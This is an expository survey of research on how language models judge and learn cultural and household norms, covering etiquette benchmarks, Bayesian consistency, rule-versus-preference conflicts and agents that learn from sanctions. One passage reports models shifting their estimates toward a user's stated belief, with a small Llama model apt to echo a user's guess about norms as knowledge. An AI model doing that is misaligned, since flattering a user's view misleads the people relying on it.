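A model can misjudge an act because it doesn't know the local rule or because it fails to apply a rule it knows. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NORMAD*, designed a test to separate these failures, using about 2,600 short stories based on etiquette in 75 countries. Each story ends by asking whether a character's behaviour was acceptable, with yes, no or neutral as the possible answers. The story doesn't name the country. Instead, the model is separately given the country, the country with an abstract value such as "hygiene in dining", or an explicit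 rule, such as not eating with the left hand. Errors the model makes when given the rule are failures to apply it, while additional errors when it is given only the country suggest that it doesn't know the rule.

Two graduate students agreed with the answer key 95.6% of the time when they had the rule as a hint. Students from India, China and South Korea, who each judged 12 stories about their own country, scored 91.6% with the value and country. Rao and colleagues did not test people with the country alone. The best models of 2024 scored up to 88% with the rule, about 60% with the value and country, and 51% to 56% with the country alone.

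Newer models appear to have improved little when given only the country. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, repeated the test with two recent commercial models and five small open ones. They also ran a version that left out the neutral stories and allowed only yes-or-no answers. The table gives the results for the commercial models. The yes-or-no figures are averages of the accuracy on acceptable acts and the accuracy on unacceptable acts.

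| Model and test | Rule | Value and country | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, original test | 90% | 63% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, yes or no | 98% | 86% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, original test | 93% | 72% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, yes or no | 98% | 97% | 94% |

The neutral stories account for most of the low scores on the original test. Rao and colleagues created them by pairing a story with an irrelevant rule from another part of the world. For instance, a story about greeting and thanking a host comes with a rule about dressing neatly. A model can identify the story as neutral when it is given the rule, but not when it is given only the word "Peru", which doesn't specify the rule being tested. Neutral stories make up 30.5% of the collection, so a model that judged every other story correctly but never answered "neutral" would score 69.5%, close to Gemini's 65%.

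The yes-or-no results are easier to interpret. Both models almost always apply a rule correctly when they are given it. When given only the country, GPT-5.6 Luna loses 20 points, so it either lacks many of the rules or fails to recall them, while Gemini loses only four. The "neutral" answer also makes an earlier result hard to interpret. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) found that GPT-5 scored 59% on NormAd with no country and 54% with one. The drop could reflect a change in how often it answered "neutral" as well as poor use of the country.

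When cultures meet, a model must also judge whether a rule applies. Singh and colleagues tested this separately, and the two commercial models usually answered correctly when shown the rule. Three of the small models were 55 to 60 percentage points more likely to call a rule inapplicable when the character had broken it than when the character had followed it. Their answers mixed up whether the rule applied with whether the act was wrong. Asking one of them, Gemma, to write a short reason before answering reduced the gap from 56 points to 15.

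### Revising a judgment when the country is revealed

A model that first judges an act without knowing the country should change its estimate by the right amount when it learns where the act took place. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tested this with NormAd stories. They asked each model for the probability that an act was acceptable, then for the same probability given the country. They also asked how likely the country was if the act was acceptable, and how likely if it was not. Bayes' rule combines these answers into the revised estimate that the model should give to be consistent with itself:

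P(acceptable | country) = P(country | acceptable) × P(acceptable) / P(country)

In the example of the two groups, a consistent model initially gives a probability of 0.62 that the act is acceptable. Its probability that B's norms apply is 0.13 if the act is acceptable (0.08/0.62) and 0.84 if it is not (0.32/0.38). Once it is told that B's norms apply, its probability that the act is acceptable should fall to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.32) = 0.2. If it answered 0.5, it would have revised its judgment too little.

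The models were often inconsistent. The typical error was about 20 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45 for Mistral 7B. These figures combine the country task with two others, forecasting how conversations end and judging the morality of acts, so the errors on the country task alone may differ.

The country task is also sensitive to small changes in the answers. With 75 possible countries, the average probability of any one is just over 1%. Changing one such answer from 1% to 2% can shift the calculated estimate from 50% to 67%. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from the difficulty of stating small probabilities. A model can also be consistent but inaccurate, since it can revise its judgment in perfect agreement with a wrong idea of Egyptian etiquette.

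Atwell and colleagues also tested whether a user's opinion changed the model's answer. Across the three tasks, adding "I believe" to a statement of the outcome shifted GPT-4o-mini's estimates enough to raise a 50% estimate to about 60%. Most of that shift also occurred when the prompt attributed the opinion to someone else, so the model was mainly treating the opinion as evidence. The smallest Llama model's estimates shifted much more, and nearly all of that shift depended on the opinion being the user's own. Such a model could repeat a user's guess about local norms back to them as if it were knowledge.

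### A rule against a personal preference

A model can represent a rule correctly and still be wrong about how firmly people hold to it. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (*Whose Norms?*, 2026) introduced PACT, a benchmark in which a local rule conflicts with what someone wants to do. They took rules from NormAd and from CultureAtlas, a collection based on Wikipedia, and had GPT-4o write a plausible preference that conflicts with each one. In one scenario, a visitor to a home in Afghanistan would rather wear a loose scarf than a hijab that covers the hair. In another, a diner in the United States would rather round up the bill than tip 15% to 20%.

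Each scenario has a person who acts and another who receives the action. Borah and colleagues varied the age and gender of both, and whether the person acting was local, from a nearby country or from far away. This produced 318,720 versions, in which models chose between following the culture and allowing the preference.

Borah and colleagues report on their project page that country context shifted these choices by 7.8 percentage points, age by 1.0 and gender by 0.7. This comparison exaggerates the importance of the country's name. Age and gender had two values each and varied within the same scenario, but there were up to 149 countries, each with its own rules. Part of the 7.8 points therefore reflects differences between the rules themselves, such as between one about religious dress and one about tipping.

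The comparison is fairer when only the origin of the person acting changes. In the CultureAtlas scenarios, models allowed the preference least often for locals, and the rate ranged from 12.2% to 16.7% across the three distances. The models apparently judged foreigners less strictly. The rate varied much more between models, from 0.8% for Mistral to 34.2% for Llama.

The models' answers also depended on what the people involved wanted. Five larger models let the preference override the rule 1.9% of the time when only the person acting wanted this, 8.7% when only the other person did, and 26.2% when both did.

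### People agree least about their own culture

These scenarios have no correct answer, so Borah and colleagues put 63 of them to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants said what they would do themselves and what most people would consider appropriate. Brazilians chose the preference 42% of the time when answering for themselves, but 30% of the time when judging what most people would consider appropriate. For South Africans, the figures were 34% and 41%.

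Agreement was lowest when people judged scenarios set in their own country. About 80% of participants chose the more common answer for those scenarios, compared with 89% to 91% for nearby countries and 88% for distant ones. Borah and colleagues suggest that people see familiar norms as more negotiable. The instructions may also have widened the gap by saying which option followed the local expectation. Someone who knows nothing about Nepal can defer to that description, whereas a Nepali may know when people ignore it. High agreement among outsiders is therefore poor evidence of a firm norm, and a model trained on their judgments would probably predict more agreement than exists among locals.

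The models often chose the majority's answer without matching how divided people were. When its prompt included no nationality or other personal details, Qwen judged following the rule appropriate in about 97% of cases. Its estimates differed from the share of people who thought so by 21.5 percentage points on average. When asked about giving up a bus seat in Argentina, 73% of participants preferred to stay seated, but the models always chose to offer the seat.

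Borah and colleagues also tested whether models gave more varied answers where people disagreed more. They asked each model to answer as people of different countries, ages and genders, but this had little effect on most answers, so there was little variation to compare. The best correlation, for GPT-5.4-mini, was only 0.24. This low correlation shows that this kind of role-play doesn't reveal which norms people dispute. A model might do better if asked directly what percentage of people would accept an act, a method that worked better for the opinion surveys discussed earlier.

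The order of the options had a larger effect than age or gender. When asked what it would do, OLMo chose the culture's option 42% of the time when that option came first and 88% when it came second. Borah and colleagues randomised the order in the full benchmark, which keeps order from biasing the averages, but a user who asks once could get either answer depending on the order.

### Household rules that collide

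Rules within one culture can conflict even in ordinary requests. Someone serving drinks who asks for "the mug" probably wants a clean one, but someone washing up probably wants a dirty one. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, used such requests in SNIC, a test of whether language models could guide a household robot. Its 9,000 scenes cover seven unstated norms and two conflicts. In one conflict, removing a hazard takes priority over cleaning, and in the other, picking up dirty items takes priority over picking up books.

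GPT-4.1, the best model tested, chose the expected object 57% of the time from a description of the scene. Adding a precise list of the objects and their properties in a formal language raised this only to 60%, so vague descriptions were not the main problem. Also adding a list of the norms raised it to 99.6%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini rose from 43% to 94%. As with NormAd, the models could apply a rule they were given but had trouble supplying it themselves.

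The list stated that hazards come first, so GPT-4.1 had the priority as well as the rules. The 99.6% result therefore doesn't show that it can resolve a new conflict between norms. A robot in a real kitchen would often have to infer the priority.

It is also unclear how many of the original errors people would consider errors. Abrams and colleagues wrote 120 scenes and asked roughly nine or ten people what the request in each one meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object they expected got the most votes or tied for the most, and generated the 9,000 from those. When the task was serving with clean items, 59% of the answers named only the expected object. In the two kinds of conflict, 37% and 31% did, although many other people selected it along with something else. The agreement statistic for the conflict scenes was close to zero, the level expected by chance. A model that chose another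 object in those scenes may have scored zero even though many people made the same choice.

### When a refusal may mean yes

Sometimes a norm changes what words mean. In taarof, a Persian form of ritual politeness, a guest may refuse an offer they would like to accept, and the host is expected to insist. Gohari Sadr and colleagues (2025) tested language models on such exchanges in *We Politely Insist*. In one example, a colleague in Iran offers to share lunch, and the model thanks the colleague and accepts at once. The reply is polite by most standards, but it omits the expected first refusal.

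Suppose half of all guests are hungry, and guests who are not hungry always refuse food. If 90% of hungry guests also refuse the first offer out of politeness, a guest who refuses has a 47% chance of being hungry. If only 5% of hungry guests refuse out of politeness, the chance is about 5%. In the first setting, a model that takes every refusal literally will take the food away from 90% of the hungry guests.

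Taarof does not govern every exchange in Iran, so a model that learned to refuse every offer would still make mistakes. Gohari Sadr and colleagues therefore included situations where taarof does not apply. They also ran versions in Persian and versions that did not mention Iran, because a model has to use clues such as language and country to tell whether an answer is ritual or literal.

### The majority norm or the range of judgments

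Researchers disagree about what a model should predict when judgments conflict. One argument for predicting the majority norm is that a norm is a shared standard, so a few people's dissent doesn't change what the group expects. Another is that acting requires a single answer, since a robot can hand over only one mug. The majority view is also easier to measure than the exact level of support. If 80% of a group accepts an act, a random sample of nine people will have a majority in favour 98% of the time, but the share in favour will typically differ from 80% by about 13 percentage points.

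The main argument for predicting the range is that a majority label isn't enough to decide whether to act when the possible harm and benefit are unequal. If an act does three times as much harm when it is unacceptable as it does good when it is acceptable, it is worth doing only when more than 75% of people accept it. Acceptance rates of 62% and 95% produce the same majority label but call for different decisions. The range also preserves minority views. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their source, the Cultural Atlas, records only each country's dominant norms, so NormAd counts a model as wrong if it correctly predicts a minority community's differing judgment.

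A test can also accept several answers without asking for exact percentages. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025) gave models five possible conversational replies and scored their choices against the range that people in a given country find acceptable. Five models averaged 64% for both the United States and the Netherlands, but 49% for India. The scores are consistent with 48 items per country, which would give each score a standard error of about seven points, so smaller differences between countries mean little. This approach doesn't penalise a reply merely because another is more common, but it doesn't measure how many people would object.

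The range is the better target where there is enough human data to measure it, because the majority can be calculated from the range but not the other way round. The range has to come from answers to the right question. The Brazilians in the PACT study were more willing to break a rule than to call breaking it appropriate, so their own choices would make the norm look weaker than they believed it to be. Each group whose norms might apply also needs its own range. In the example of the two groups, a model that predicts 62% acceptance has the combined range exactly right, but a visitor couldn't tell from it that the act would please one host and offend the other.

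## Learning a group's norms from how it reacts

A visitor who can't tell which norms apply may find out by watching how people react. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) argues that AI systems need to do the same, because fixed values and documents can't keep up with the shared judgments that organise a society. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) call this normative competence, which they define as the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviour and adjust future actions accordingly.

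### The case against storing norms in advance

Part of the argument is that there are so many norms. In *Reading the Room*, which Hadfield co-wrote, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out that groups classify almost every behaviour as acceptable or not. Even a permission such as "people may read what they like" is a norm. Many norms, such as dress codes and greeting rituals, are also arbitrary, so a system can't work them out by asking what causes harm. Norms can also form quickly, sometimes within a single series of interactions.

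The essay adds that written rules are always incomplete. Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent choose its suppliers, and one supplier's salesperson sends emails insulting a political party. The retailer's instructions probably don't cover this. Laws and customs usually fill such gaps, but they are incomplete too. One community might want the agent to ignore the emails, while another might want it to drop the supplier.

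The argument shows that stored knowledge will stop being sufficient, but not how soon. It is most convincing for a workplace or an online forum, whose conventions are local and seldom written down. It is less convincing for broad national values, some of which have barely changed in decades of surveys.

### Why norms can change suddenly

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines norms by the reactions that support them. In this account, behaviour is normative when strangers across a society share a habit of approving of it or disapproving of the alternative. A sanction doesn't have to reach the offender, because people also learn from gossip about what happened to others. Reactions matter most for norms that nobody can state precisely, such as how close to stand during a conversation.

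Each sanction also shows onlookers that the act is punishable, which makes them more likely to punish it themselves. This bandwagon effect helps established norms persist, but it can also speed their collapse. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe a tipping point as the level of adoption after which a new norm keeps spreading until everyone follows it.

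Suppose a share p of a group has adopted a new norm, and each person penalises those who follow the other one. Following the new norm then brings penalties proportional to 1 − p, and keeping the old one brings penalties proportional to p. If people have no private preference, the tipping point is 50%. If they like the new norm enough to put up with 0.4 units of penalty, they switch when 1 − p − 0.4 is less than p, which means when p is above 30%. Adoption would then die out from 25% but spread to everyone from 35%, so two surveys ten points apart could precede opposite outcomes.

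Real groups are less uniform than this. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment by Centola and others (2018) in which a committed minority, once large enough, could convert a whole group to its convention. They also note that informal disapproval did much to end smoking in public places before comprehensive bans. But some harmful norms last for decades, so tipping points are worth watching for but shouldn't be expected in general.

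### Simulated agents that learned from punishment

An early test of learning from sanctions used simulated agents with no knowledge of human societies. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) put 16 agents in a world with red, green and blue berries. A colour grew faster when it occupied more of the patches, so the group did best by planting a single colour. Half the agents got double reward for red berries and the other half for green. All gained more from eating than from planting, which tempted them to leave the planting to others.

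Agents could zap a neighbour, freezing it for 25 steps. A second zap soon after removed it for a while and cost it 10 points. Each agent changed colour to match the berry it had last planted, and could turn grey after eating, so its neighbours could see what it had been doing.

Vinitsky and colleagues gave each agent a classifier, a small model that predicted whether the group would punish what the agent saw. They trained it on every chance that anyone in the group had to zap another agent, counting a zap as disapproval and holding back as approval. Agents received a small bonus for zapping when the classifier predicted disapproval and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it didn't.

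Groups with the classifier converged on one colour more often and collected more reward. The number of zaps did not fall, so the improvement came from better-aimed punishment. But the classifier amplified whatever pattern appeared early, and some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred.

Agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than agents with no classifier but worse than agents with access to every sanction. An agent sees fewer examples on its own, and gossip or a public record can supply some of the ones it misses.

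The experiment also revealed a problem with tracking changes in norms. In tests on a related game about cleaning up pollution, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell if the classifier kept learning throughout, so Vinitsky and colleagues froze it partway through training. They suggest that once agents stop doing something, nobody punishes it any more, and the classifier stops classifying it as forbidden, but they could not confirm this. A frozen classifier can't adapt to later changes in norms, and adapting to such changes is the main reason to learn from sanctions.

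### A newcomer and 48 invented rules

Wynn and colleagues gave language models a similar problem, using rules the models were unlikely to have learned from training text. They wrote 48 norms for phrasing a reply. Thirty-eight were ordinary instructions, such as including a check mark or using fewer than 50 words. The other ten used made-up words, such as "brimble" in place of "because".

In each run, a newcomer discussed 50 difficult multiple-choice questions with two established agents, over three rounds per question:

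1. The established agents know the norm and always follow it.
2. The newcomer mostly watches at first, then takes part more and more often.
3. If its message follows the norm, the others share their answers and reasoning.
4. If not, they reply only "No response."

The newcomer was Gemma-3 4B, a small model that stood to gain from learning the norm because seeing the others' reasoning helped it considerably. In the simplest version, it had only a record of its last ten discussions. It largely failed to follow the norms, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Using Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, did not solve the problem.

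Wynn and colleagues then added a module that rewrote the newcomer's message before it was sent. They tried four designs:

- **Direct edit** shows a model transcripts of the established agents and asks it to make the message consistent with them.
- **Infer then edit** has the model describe the norm in a sentence or two, then apply the description.
- **Theory of mind** keeps a record of what each agent seems to believe and enforce, and revises its guess about the norm after each discussion.
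- **Contrast** compares messages that the group accepted with messages that it refused to answer.

Direct edit worked best, following the norm 61% of the time on average. Infer then edit depended heavily on the model doing the rewriting, with rates of 6% for Qwen3 8B, 12% for GPT-5 Nano and 63% for Gemma4 31B. The other two designs, theory of mind and contrast, together followed the norm about half the time, if the reported averages weight the modules equally. Theory of mind did well on simple symbols, while contrast learned some rules very well and others not at all.

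The type of norm mattered as much as the design. These averages cover all the modules and models, and some of the categories overlap:

| Type of norm | Example | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| Small insertion | Include a check mark | 61% |
| Invented word, or a fixed opening or ending | Begin with "gramblix" | About 45% |
| Minimum count | Use "AI" at least three times | 42% |
| Control of the whole reply | Use fewer than 50 words | 32% |
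| Substitution | Replace "and" with "drendal" | 30% |
| Exact count | Use "true" exactly twice | 17% |

Another table in the paper gives lower rates for many individual norms, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. Small changes in wording also had large effects. With direct edit, Qwen followed a rule to begin its replies with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the same rule with "zorbax" only 2% of the time.

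Not all of these results measure learning from sanctions. Direct edit and infer then edit use only examples of correct behaviour, so the most successful design did not involve interpreting refusals. The comparison with memory alone is also uneven, because in three of the modules the model is told that there is a hidden norm or criterion to find, which is not in the newcomer's own instructions. A model that uses "true" three times instead of twice may have found the rule but miscounted. Stating the rule outright, as in the etiquette tests, would distinguish miscounting from failing to find the rule.

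### Copying habits along with the rule

When everyone in a community follows a norm, it looks like any other habit. Wynn and colleagues therefore gave the established agents individual quirks that nobody enforced. In one run, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, and the quirks were a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The theory-of-mind module inferred that every reply had to contain all four.

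The better a model followed the norm, the more often it copied the quirks, and many models copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. The two designs that used sanctions copied quirks somewhat less. Wynn and colleagues call copying the quirks over-imitation, a term from research on children, who also copy adults' pointless actions.

Copying everything is a reasonable precaution when it has no downside and an agent that misses the norm is excluded. But the transcripts could have been used to rule out some of the quirks as norms. If one established agent uses a star and another doesn't, and each still answers the other, the star can't be compulsory.

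Wynn and colleagues limited replies to 200 words and gave the agents long-winded quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or listing at least twelve numbered steps, so that copying a quirk would use up much of the limit. They told the newcomer and its module about the limit. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. Both fell by more than half for Gemma4 31B, the strongest model used in the modules.

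Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying despite the penalty, based partly on the drop being largest for the models that had copied most before. Their conclusion is plausible, but the sonnets and lists may also have made the real norm harder to spot. Wynn and colleagues contrast the models with children, who copy pointless actions less when doing so has a downside. Because the studies of children used different tasks, the comparison suggests that children copy more selectively but doesn't show how much more.

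### Repeated conversations in five cultures

Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, tested learning with norms closer to real life. They built 1,264 scenarios from existing collections of norms for China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. In each one, a learner has a goal, such as getting a favour, and talks to a character from one of these cultures for up to four turns. The character, played by Gemma4 31B, grants the favour only if the learner observes the relevant norm, and doesn't explain the norm.

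Afterwards, the same model judges the learner, giving it a reputation score of 1 for following the norm, 0 for partly following it, or −1 for breaking it. In the most successful memory method, the learner then reads the conversation and the score, writes down general norms, and retrieves them in similar situations. In another method, the learner updates its notes at every turn, based on what the character seems to believe and want.

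The researchers ran 50 scenarios per culture three times each. The table gives average scores, with those for the memory methods taken from the second and third attempts:

| Learner | No memory | Notes updated every turn | Notes written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Gemma4-E2B | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
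| Llama3-8B | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Llama3-3B | −0.18 | −0.23 | −0.06 |

Notes written after the conversation helped every model, but notes updated every turn made both Llama models worse, perhaps because they gave too much weight to single remarks. Most of the improvement came by the second attempt.

These scores come from repeating the same scenarios, so trying the notes in new scenarios is a better test. There, the notes raised Gemma4-E4B's score by 0.12 points and Qwen3-8B's by 0.06. Gemma improved in every culture, and Qwen improved in all but the Saudi scenarios. Scores range from −1 to 1, so a gain of 0.12 is equivalent to turning six failures in every hundred conversations into successes. Gemma's gain in new scenarios was a little over half its gain in repeated ones, and Qwen's was about a third.

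The models may have improved partly because the notes reminded them of norms they had already learned from text. To check, Liu and colleagues wrote 15 scenarios with reversed norms, such as showing special respect to children instead of older people, and removed any mention of a culture. Notes raised Gemma's score from −0.42 to −0.03, which is still slightly below neutral. Recalling real customs could not have produced this gain, but its size is uncertain because there were so few scenarios.

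The learners also did not always follow the norms they wrote down. The two Gemma models wrote norms that were about equally close to the real ones, but the larger model scored much higher. The learners scored highest in New Zealand and among the lowest in China, even though their notes were closer to the real norms for China. Their existing habits probably fitted New Zealand better.

The feedback was imperfect, though much clearer than in ordinary life, where people don't usually receive scores for their behavior. Human checkers accepted 92% of the judge's decisions in a sample of 60, and the character gave away the norm in 8% of a sample of successful conversations. Every participant in these conversations was a language model, so the results show that models can learn documented norms from simulated reactions, but not that they can learn from the people those norms describe.

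### Rare and ambiguous reactions

Invented norms make learning harder than it often is in practice, because real norms are related to one another. Someone who learns that a household removes shoes at the door can guess that it also cares about clean floors, but can't infer a group's other rules from knowing that it says "gramblix". The invented setting is easier in other ways, because the norm never changes and the sanction comes immediately and always in the same words.

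Real sanctions are easy to misread. Leibo and colleagues recount how Jean Briggs, an anthropologist who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada, misunderstood repeated warnings against displaying emotion in public, so her hosts had to use stronger and stronger sanctions. Leibo and colleagues expect newcomers to adopt a group's norms only if they can recognise its sanctions, and what counts as a sanction is itself a local convention.

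Sanctions can also be rare. The raters surveyed by Rai and colleagues mostly expected strangers to do nothing, and the offender would not see gossip. Suppose strangers visibly react to one breach in five, and look annoyed for unrelated reasons 5% of the time. A newcomer who starts out thinking an act is as likely to be forbidden as allowed can update as follows:

- After one annoyed reaction, the probability that the act is forbidden rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05), or 80%.
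- After one uneventful attempt, it falls only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.95), or 46%.

The probability that the act is forbidden would fall below 10% only after 13 attempts in a row with no visible reaction. If the act is forbidden, most of those attempts will offend people who don't show it.

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge this problem. They measure an agent's competence by how close its results come to those of an agent that already knows the norms, and they note that there is a limit to how close it can get if it can learn a rule only by breaking it. Some mistakes also get a newcomer excluded from the group, which leaves it with no more reactions to learn from. Newcomers can avoid much of the problem by watching what happens to others, or by asking when someone is available to answer.

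### When a group enforces an unfair rule

A group's reactions show which behavior it punishes, but not whether that behavior should be punished. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a road with a speed limit of 65 miles per hour where everyone drives at 75 and honks at slower drivers. A car that learned only from the honking would learn to break the law. In a town that shuns businesses for hiring people of a low caste, a system that learned only from sanctions would learn to discriminate.

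The people who sanction others may not represent the group. On social media, sharing an outraged post takes almost no effort, and a large pile-on can create the illusion that everyone agrees. A model trained on those reactions would learn the judgments of the most vocal people and could classify a disputed norm as settled.

Systems that also punish others could make this worse. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want AI agents to help enforce norms, for instance by refusing to deal with companies that flout the law. Otherwise, they argue, replacing people with AI agents would weaken the pressure to comply. But the blue-berry groups show that agents that learn from one another's punishments can entrench a rule that none of them prefers to the alternatives. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some settings their method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

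The Knight First Amendment Institute essay distinguishes competence (avoiding sanctions) from compliance (following the community's rules even when nobody would notice a breach). Compliance prevents an agent from exploiting weak enforcement, but it doesn't make an unfair rule fair. To address unfair rules, the essay proposes democratic control through public bodies, such as citizen assemblies, that would set standards and answer agents' questions as they arise. Agents could then ask before acting instead of learning from their mistakes, and people could contest a bad rule openly. These bodies' written rules would also be incomplete, so the essay suggests referring unclear cases to human juries or to predictions of their verdicts.

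### Combining reactions with stored knowledge

Stored knowledge is available before the first mistake. It also covers acts that a newcomer should never try out, and it can include laws and objections that the local group ignores. Reactions are better for learning unwritten conventions and norms that have changed since the training data was collected. A model can combine the two, much as a survey estimate can be corrected with a small local sample.

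One way is to treat the stored estimate as if it came from a certain number of earlier reactions. Suppose a model's stored knowledge suggests that 80% of people accept an act, but in this group only 30% do. If the model gives its stored estimate the weight of ten reactions, then after n new ones its estimate will on average be

(0.8 × 10 + 0.3n)/(10 + n)

It takes 15 reactions to bring this down to 50%, or three if the stored estimate has the weight of only two reactions. A low weight lets the model adapt quickly, but also lets a few unusual people mislead it.

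How much weight a newcomer should give its stored knowledge depends on how accurate that knowledge is for the kind of act in question. For example, GPT-5's estimates tracked differences between societies fairly well for kissing on the mouth but hardly at all for talking. A newcomer relying on GPT-5 should therefore need more evidence to abandon what it has learned about kissing, while a few disapproving reactions should be enough for it to revise its estimate of when talking is appropriate.
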